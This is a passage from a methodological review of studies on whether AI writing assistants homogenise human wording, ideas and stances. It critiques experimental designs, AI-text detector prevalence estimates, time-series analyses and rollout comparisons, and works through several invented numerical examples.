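Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, compared key points using embeddings, a method that depends less on exact wording. Their 247 writers each wrote an argumentative and a creative essay. Some worked alone, some got feedback from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some got feedback from both models in different roles. For argumentative essays, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

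The average similarity of key points was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. One assistant made ideas significantly more alike (p = 0.033), though by only 0.013. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more diversity than one, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.065). If the benefit is real, it could come from using two companies' models, from their separate roles or from the extra feedback, since all three changed together. The assistants mainly commented on people's writing instead of continuing their sentences, which may be why a single assistant had only a small effect.

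The stage at which a person contributes may also matter. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied stories that were planned, written, reviewed and revised in turn. Stories by AI alone were less diverse than stories by people alone, but some of the diversity returned when a person did the planning and AI did the rest. Because the result comes from stories, it is only weak evidence about political opinions, but it fits Burtch's idea that people keep the choices they make themselves.

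### A rating of each essay is not a measure of shared ideas

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) report both large convergence and some divergence. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays under three prompts, then had GPT-5 rate every version from 1 to 5 on features such as cohesion and argument depth. The variance of the cohesion ratings fell by 68–78%. Before rewriting, the least cohesive third of essays averaged 2.09 and the most cohesive third 3.49. When the prompt simply asked GPT-5-mini to improve the essay, the rewritten versions of these two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12.

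The variance in argument depth fell by about half under the prompts to improve the essay or to rewrite it in the model's own way, but rose by 89% under the prompt for a stronger argument structure and counterarguments. Ratings for "perspective plurality", meaning how many viewpoints an essay covers and how well it combines them, varied more under all three prompts.

That last result does not mean the essays' viewpoints became more diverse. Suppose the rewritten essays each contain one, two or three viewpoints, always from the same list of three. Their ratings would vary a lot, but the essays would share nearly all their ideas. The original essays also averaged only 1.62 on this scale, close to its minimum, which left little room for their ratings to vary.

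No students used AI in this study, so despite its title, it can't show whether their thinking became more alike. A model rewrote the essays, and students might have rejected some of its changes. The judge was from the same family as that model, so part of the drop in variance may come from the judge rating the model's style of cohesion uniformly highly.

### Scoring cultural content

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) combined embeddings with hand-coding in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which supplied 53% of the text for the Indian writers who used it and 42% for the Americans. The average similarity between Indian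 and American essays was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. The four groups' essays were similar in length, so length probably doesn't explain the rise.

Some of this convergence was in wording. A classifier that guessed the writer's country from the leave request was right 83% of the time when people wrote without the assistant and 60% when they wrote with it, though the task didn't ask about food, festivals or celebrities. Indian writers' vocabulary also became more varied and closer to the Americans'.

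To score cultural content, the researchers read the Indian writers' essays on the first three topics and recorded the foods, festivals and people they mentioned. The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival.

| Indian writers' choices | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indian public figure | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Christmas as favourite festival | 3 of 24 (13%) | 5 of 36 (14%) |
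| Sushi as favourite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

These numbers are too small to establish that people's choices changed, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The 95% interval for the 10-point fall in Indian public figures runs from a 35-point fall to a 16-point rise.

They also compared how people described the same dish or festival, looking for lost details and for descriptions that seemed written for outsiders. Unassisted essays about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to use phrases such as "happiness and warmth". They support this with examples rather than counts. They also say assisted essays left out details such as bursting firecrackers, yet the assisted Diwali essay they print mentions bursting fireworks. A codebook listing rituals, deities, regional dishes and family customs would make the comparison firmer by letting coders count how many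 of these each essay mentions.

### The missing evidence on views

The experiments offer good evidence that wording converges, weaker evidence that ideas do, and almost no evidence about whether stances do. Readers' impressions of writers and the complexity of the writing also converge, but these aren't views. Essays can share more of their arguments and still divide evenly between support and opposition, because both sides often discuss the same few issues. For example, supporters and opponents of the minimum-wage rise might all start writing about the price of coffee.

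To fill this gap, the minimum-wage team would compare the variance of human-corrected stance labels between people randomly assigned to write with an assistant and those assigned to write without one. With human labels for all 4,000 essays, the 95% interval for the fall in variance from 0.65 to 0.56 would run from about 0.05 to 0.12. Scoring the arguments separately from stance would show whether people who still disagree have begun to frame the issue in the same way.

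### Resampling writers instead of pairs

Counting pairs of texts as separate observations makes a result look far more certain than it is, because one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 24 Indian and 29 American writers worked without the assistant, forming 24 × 29 = 696 pairs on each of four topics, or 2,784 in total. Those who used the assistant formed another 4,176 pairs. The significance test treated all 6,960 pairs as independent, although only 118 people took part.

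Suppose each writer's general tendency to resemble other people accounts for a tenth of the variation between pairs. By a rough calculation, the test statistic for the rise in similarity between Indians and Americans would fall from 18 to about 3.7, which is still above the significance threshold of about 2. The statistic for the rise among Indian writers alone would fall from 7.2 to about 1.5 and would no longer be significant. The true share could be smaller or larger than a tenth.

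The minimum-wage team can avoid the problem with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the sample.

1. Draw writers at random from each group, allowing repeats, until the new group is as large as the original. Keep all of a writer's texts together.
2. Correct the label shares with the coded essays in this new sample, then recalculate the measure. For pairwise similarity, leave out any pair that matches a text with its own copy.
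3. Record the difference between the groups and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

To test significance, the team can shuffle writers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones. Kumar and colleagues resampled and shuffled individual essays rather than pairs of essays. Each writer produced only one essay per prompt, so within a prompt, resampling essays is the same as resampling writers.

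Padmakumar and He's 38 writers each wrote under all three conditions, and many took part more than once. To match this design, anyone reanalysing the data should resample writers, keeping each writer's essays together, and shuffle the condition labels within each session.

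## Estimating AI influence on values in public writing

Newspapers, forums and petition sites mix assisted text with text that people wrote alone, which dilutes any effect an assistant has on the whole corpus. If a share π of the texts had AI help (the prevalence), and that help moved each one by an average of Δ, then

$$\text{change in corpus mean} = \pi \times \Delta$$

With a prevalence of 20% and the invented study's shift of 0.08, the average stance moves by only 0.016. It would move by the same amount if eight in every 1,000 texts switched from *against* to *for*.

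A change this small is hard to detect directly. If opinions in the corpus varied as much as in the minimum-wage essays, a team comparing two years would need about 40,000 texts from each year for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even with a perfect judge. If the judge were 90% accurate, the team would also need more than 6,000 human-coded texts from each year to correct the judge's scores precisely enough, no matter how many texts it scored.

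The team could instead estimate prevalence and the average shift separately, then multiply them. With 300 coded essays per group, the interval for the invented shift ran from 0.01 to 0.15, so at 20% prevalence the corpus mean would have moved by 0.002 to 0.03.

The detector estimate and the experimental estimate have to refer to the same kind of AI help. A detector mostly finds text that a model largely wrote, while an experiment may include people who accepted only a few suggested words. People who choose to use an assistant for public writing may also be easier or harder to sway than people in an experiment.

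### Estimating prevalence with a detector

An AI-text detector is a classifier that predicts from a text's style whether a language model wrote it. Its sensitivity *S* is the share of assisted texts it flags, and its false-positive rate *F* is the share of unassisted texts it flags. Altogether it flags

$$f = \pi S + (1 - \pi)F$$

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 20% of texts had AI help. It flags 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 16.8% of the corpus. A team that knows both error rates can work back to the true figure:

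$$\pi = \frac{f - F}{S - F} = \frac{0.168 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} = 0.20$$

If the sensitivity were 60%, the same 16.8% flag rate would mean a prevalence of 27%. False positives matter most when AI use is rare. At a true prevalence of 1%, this detector would flag 1.8% of texts, and people would have written more than half of those without AI.

Researchers can check an AI detector's false-positive rate on text written before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) did this with 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The detector GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the 2020 to 2022 admissions cycles. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay as primarily AI-written for 56% of applicants, although the programme banned AI use. The true figure is probably higher, since the researchers counted only confident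 classifications and left out lighter use.

However, 56% is a share of applicants, and each applicant wrote five essays. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays. At that rate, 26% of the 2025 essays would be AI-written (0.56 × 2.32/5), and a team would need this figure to estimate a corpus average. Isley and colleagues also cite an estimate by Lee and colleagues that about 8–10% of the text looked AI-generated in essays sent to a competitive engineering school in the year after ChatGPT's release. That estimate is a share of text, not of applicants or essays.

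Sensitivity is harder to check than the false positive rate, because AI assistance ranges from correcting a comma to writing a complete draft, and no test set covers every case.

### Opinion pages and parliaments

Newspaper opinion pages are an obvious place to look for AI influence on values, because their writers argue for positions. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or fully AI-generated. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles from the same period. The writers of the flagged opinion pieces included senators, chief executives and Nobel prize winners. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the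 researchers checked by hand mentioned AI, so disclosure can't replace detection.

The choice of detector could change these figures a lot. Pangram flagged about 1% of the 44,803 opinion pieces that the three papers had published since August 2022. An independent audit put Pangram's false-positive rate at 0.08%, so few of the flagged pieces should be false positives. But in a test on 1,000 other news articles, GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 1.6% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human. If it disagreed at the same rate on the opinion pieces, GPTZero would flag more pieces that Pangram had labelled human than Pangram flagged in total. Some of the study's authors also work for Pangram.

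Russell and colleagues estimated how much AI text newspapers publish, but not whether it takes different positions from human-written text. A team could compare the stance of flagged and unflagged opinion pieces, and detector errors alone wouldn't invalidate the comparison. With the hypothetical detector and a prevalence of 20%, about 5% of the texts in each group would be misclassified. If those errors were unrelated to stance, they would reduce a difference of 0.08 only to 0.072. Selection would be a bigger problem, because a senator who uses AI for a guest column may hold different views from a staff columnist who doesn't.

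Abdulhai and colleagues mention reports that people have used language models to generate speeches for the UK parliament. Counting those speeches would not show whether using the models changed the positions members took.

### Estimating prevalence from excess vocabulary

Researchers can also estimate how common AI-assisted writing is from words that assistants overuse. They project a word's frequency from its earlier trend, then subtract that from its actual frequency. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, including a study by Kobak and colleagues of millions of biomedical abstracts, in which a small set of marker words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. Words such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate" became known as signs of AI help.

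Suppose "underscore" would appear in 1% of texts if nobody used AI, but it appears in 5%. If AI accounts for the whole excess, at least about 4% of texts had AI help. The true prevalence will be higher, because most assisted texts don't contain the word. If it appears in 21% of assisted texts and 1% of unassisted ones, we can treat the word as a very weak detector and use the detector formula again, which gives a prevalence of (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.21 − 0.01), or 20%.

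Marker words also go out of date. Kosch and colleagues report Geng and Trotta's finding that the use of several marker words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI. If the share of assisted texts containing "underscore" fell from 21% to 11%, the word would appear in 3% of all texts. A formula that still assumed 21% would then estimate prevalence at 10%, half the true figure.

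Imitation instead makes the formula overestimate prevalence. Yakura and colleagues found the same words becoming more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. If the share of unassisted texts containing "underscore" rose from 1% to 2%, the formula would give a prevalence of 24%.

Liang and colleagues used a broader method that estimates the AI share of a whole corpus without classifying each text. Kosch and colleagues report that the method detected signs of AI modification in up to 22% of computer science papers by late 2024. An estimate based on many words is steadier than one based on a single word, but the examples of AI writing it relies on also go out of date.

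### Rival causes of a trend

Multiplying prevalence by an experimental shift assumes that the experiment's result holds for public writing. To test that assumption, researchers look for a change in the corpus after AI assistants became available, but many other things could cause such a change. The table gives invented examples of how a forum could appear to become more favourable to a higher minimum wage.

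| Rival cause | Invented example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| New authors | Students join the forum | Follow the same authors over time |
| New topics | Threads about rent replace threads about small firms | Compare posts within each topic |
| Events | A large employer cuts its staff's pay | Compare with a similar forum that lacks the assistant |
| Moderation | Moderators remove more rude posts, mostly by opponents | Count removals on each side |
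| Imitation | People who write alone borrow arguments from assisted posts | Compare forums with more and less assisted text |
| Ageing instrument | A classifier misreads new slang | Code a human sample from every year |

Unlike the other rival explanations, imitation is still an influence of AI. Prevalence times shift excludes it because that estimate counts only texts written with AI help.

Selection by readers can distort a corpus in the same way as moderation. Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, compared with similar applicants. A researcher who collected only successful applications would therefore underestimate how much applicants used AI.

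Kosch and colleagues show why researchers need a long baseline. They analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Words in the papers began getting longer before ChatGPT was released, so although the fall in reading ease after 2022 looks like an effect of ChatGPT, the researchers conclude that AI sped up an existing trend. To check whether new topics explained the change, they looked only at function words, such as "the" and "of". These words alone were enough to predict whether a paper was recent, which suggests that style had changed as well as subject matter.

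### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest design compares the average score before ChatGPT's release with the average score afterwards. This controls for stable features of a corpus, such as a forum's usual lean, but not for any of the rival causes in the table.

An interrupted time series also allows for a steady trend that was already under way. Researchers fit

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,D_t + d\,(t - t_0)D_t$$

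where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the release date and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is *b*, the sudden jump is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*. This design still can't separate ChatGPT from anything else that changed at about the same time.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* applied a similar model to 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv. The outcome was the monthly variance in writing complexity.

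| Corpus | Sudden change at release | Change in slope afterwards | Does AI use predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | Not significant | Downward | Yes (*p* = 0.002) |
| Patch news | Large fall | Downward (*p* = 0.049) | No (*p* = 0.114) |
| arXiv abstracts | Not significant | Downward | Yes (*p* = 0.036) |

The last column gives the results of Granger causality tests, which measure whether past AI use improves forecasts of variance beyond what past variance alone predicts. A positive result does not establish causation, because a third factor that affects AI use first and variance later could also produce it.

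The researchers suggest that professional editing may have protected Patch from the full effect. But the null result may simply reflect weak data. The test relied on AI-use figures from the previous 20 months, but the Patch series ended 12 months after ChatGPT's release. The other 59 of its 71 months came before the release, so nearly all the articles the detector flagged in those months must have been false alarms. The sudden fall at Patch is also odd, because one would expect newsrooms to adopt a new tool gradually.

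In any case, the study measured the complexity of writing, not values, so it can't show whether opinions converged.

The results of an interrupted time series can also depend on which earlier years it includes. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdrew a finding about two political forums on Reddit because changes in comment length had produced it. With length held fixed, the jump in similarity among conservatives' comments fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48). When Liu started the series in 2021 instead of 2019, both conservatives and liberals in the conservative forum showed a jump, and the liberals' was larger.

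Liu then treated more than 2,000 other dates as if they were ChatGPT's release. The difference between conservatives and liberals at the real date exceeded the difference at only 60% of these dates, so the real date did not stand out. The similarity among conservatives' comments also followed the news. The share of their comments that mentioned Trump helped predict this similarity, and once the model included that share, an index of AI releases no longer did.

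Tests like these can produce too many false positives even when the measure is sound. In simulations with no change in comment length and no real effect, Liu and Shu found a significant result at the 5% level in 10–15% of runs. A *p*-value just under 0.05, such as the one for the slope at Patch, is therefore weak evidence.

### A staggered rollout

A launch that reaches some places before others provides a better comparison, because a trend or event that affects everyone equally cancels out. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study Change.org, a petition website. Its AI drafting tool became fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, eleven weeks before it reached Australia. The researchers subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the other three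 countries.

The study compared countries with and without access to the tool, so it didn't require detecting AI use in individual petitions. A separate classifier estimated that the tool had generated over half of the petitions written with access. The median petition grew by 54 words from 110, and its reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056 from 0.240, though some encoders can give longer texts higher similarity scores. The tool did not increase the share of petitions that attracted a comment or ten signatures.

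These results concern wording and success, but a team could use the same rollout to study values. Suppose petitions about wages moved from 0.10 to 0.16 on the stance scale in the three countries and from 0.12 to 0.14 in Australia. The estimated effect of access would be 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.04. If half the petitions used the tool and it affected only those, the shift per assisted petition would be 0.08.

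The design relies on the countries otherwise changing in parallel, which is more plausible for word counts than for political content. On 14 October 2023, twelve days into the eleven-week period, Australia held a referendum on giving Indigenous people a representative body to advise parliament. A surge of Australian petitions about the referendum could look like an effect of not having the tool. Corpus and colleagues checked their results with New Zealand and India as additional controls, and using several such controls would be even more important in a study of values.

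### The same writers and the same papers

Matched designs compare texts that share an author, a topic or some other feature. Corpus and colleagues followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer, compared with 6% longer among those who had no access either time. An influx of new writers can't explain this difference, because the study compares petitions by the same people. But these people may be unusual, since only about 6% of the site's writers wrote more than one petition.

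Matching on measured characteristics is weaker and can increase the differences it is meant to reduce. Liu paired groups of conservative Reddit users with similar groups of liberal ones, but with only 31 liberal groups to choose from, the matching made the two sides less alike on nine of fourteen characteristics.

Peer review makes it possible to compare texts on the same subject, because several people review each paper. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had estimated that AI generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were about one point higher on average than in the human reviews. The AI-generated reviews also focused less on a paper's clarity, relevance and impact, and more on its reproducibility,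 scalability and practical uses.

Comparing a human review with an AI-generated review of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users happened to receive better papers, but generous or hurried reviewers may still be more likely to use AI. If AI caused the whole difference, it would have raised the conference's average score by about 0.2 points (0.21 × 1). The change in emphasis is more relevant to values than sentence complexity is, because it concerns what reviewers think makes research good. But these are professional standards, and a shift in them is not evidence of a shift in political or moral views.

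### A measured shift in political slant

At least one study has estimated a change in political content across a large corpus. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The study covered the three months before and after ChatGPT's release, and used the same months a year earlier as a control for seasonal changes. The main results of the petition, newspaper, admissions and peer-review studies include no comparable estimate for political or moral values.

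Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) with a phrase list built from congressional speeches in 2021. The list counts "gun violence" as a Democratic phrase, for example, and "gas prices" as a Republican one. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 further left and those by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.003 further right. These opposite shifts would largely cancel in the average for the whole forum. Most comments score so close to 0 that, by the researchers' calculation, a shift of 0.003 would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

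The researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year before the real one, and found no similar rise in polarization. This makes it less likely that the 2022 midterm elections or a long-running trend caused the rise.

The way they grouped authors could still have created the result. They classified authors as liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and November 2021, which overlaps with the first half of the control year. Some authors will have looked liberal in those months partly by chance and scored closer to the centre afterwards. The invented figures below show what happens if liberal-leaning authors' true average stays at −0.010 throughout.

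| Liberal-leaning authors (invented) | September–November | December–February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (control) | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT) | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0 |
| Difference | | | −0.003 |

The analysis shows a leftward shift of 0.003 even though nobody's views or writing changed. For conservatives, it would show an equal rightward shift. The error would be largest for people who post rarely, because classifications based on only a few comments are noisier. Wang and colleagues found that the effect among liberals was about four times larger in less active authors. They attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, which is also possible, since those authors' comments became longer and more predictable. Classifying authors only from their comments in June to August 2021 would remove the overlap and help distinguish between the two explanations.

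Solving the prevalence formula for the shift per AI-assisted comment gives another reason for doubt. If 5% of comments in those first three months had AI help, each would have had to move by 0.003/0.05, or 0.06, to produce the result. That is 20 times the distance that takes a typical comment into the most extreme 30%. ChatGPT could have indirectly affected other comments, but its direct effect would have to be implausibly large unless far more people were using it.

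The study can't provide a reliable estimate of prevalence to check this. Its detector dates from 2019 and gave the average comment a 29% probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods came before ChatGPT. The researchers then labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, so that share reflects their cutoff, not how many people used AI. They also report that these comments tended to echo the slant of whatever they replied to, but people must have written many of them without AI.
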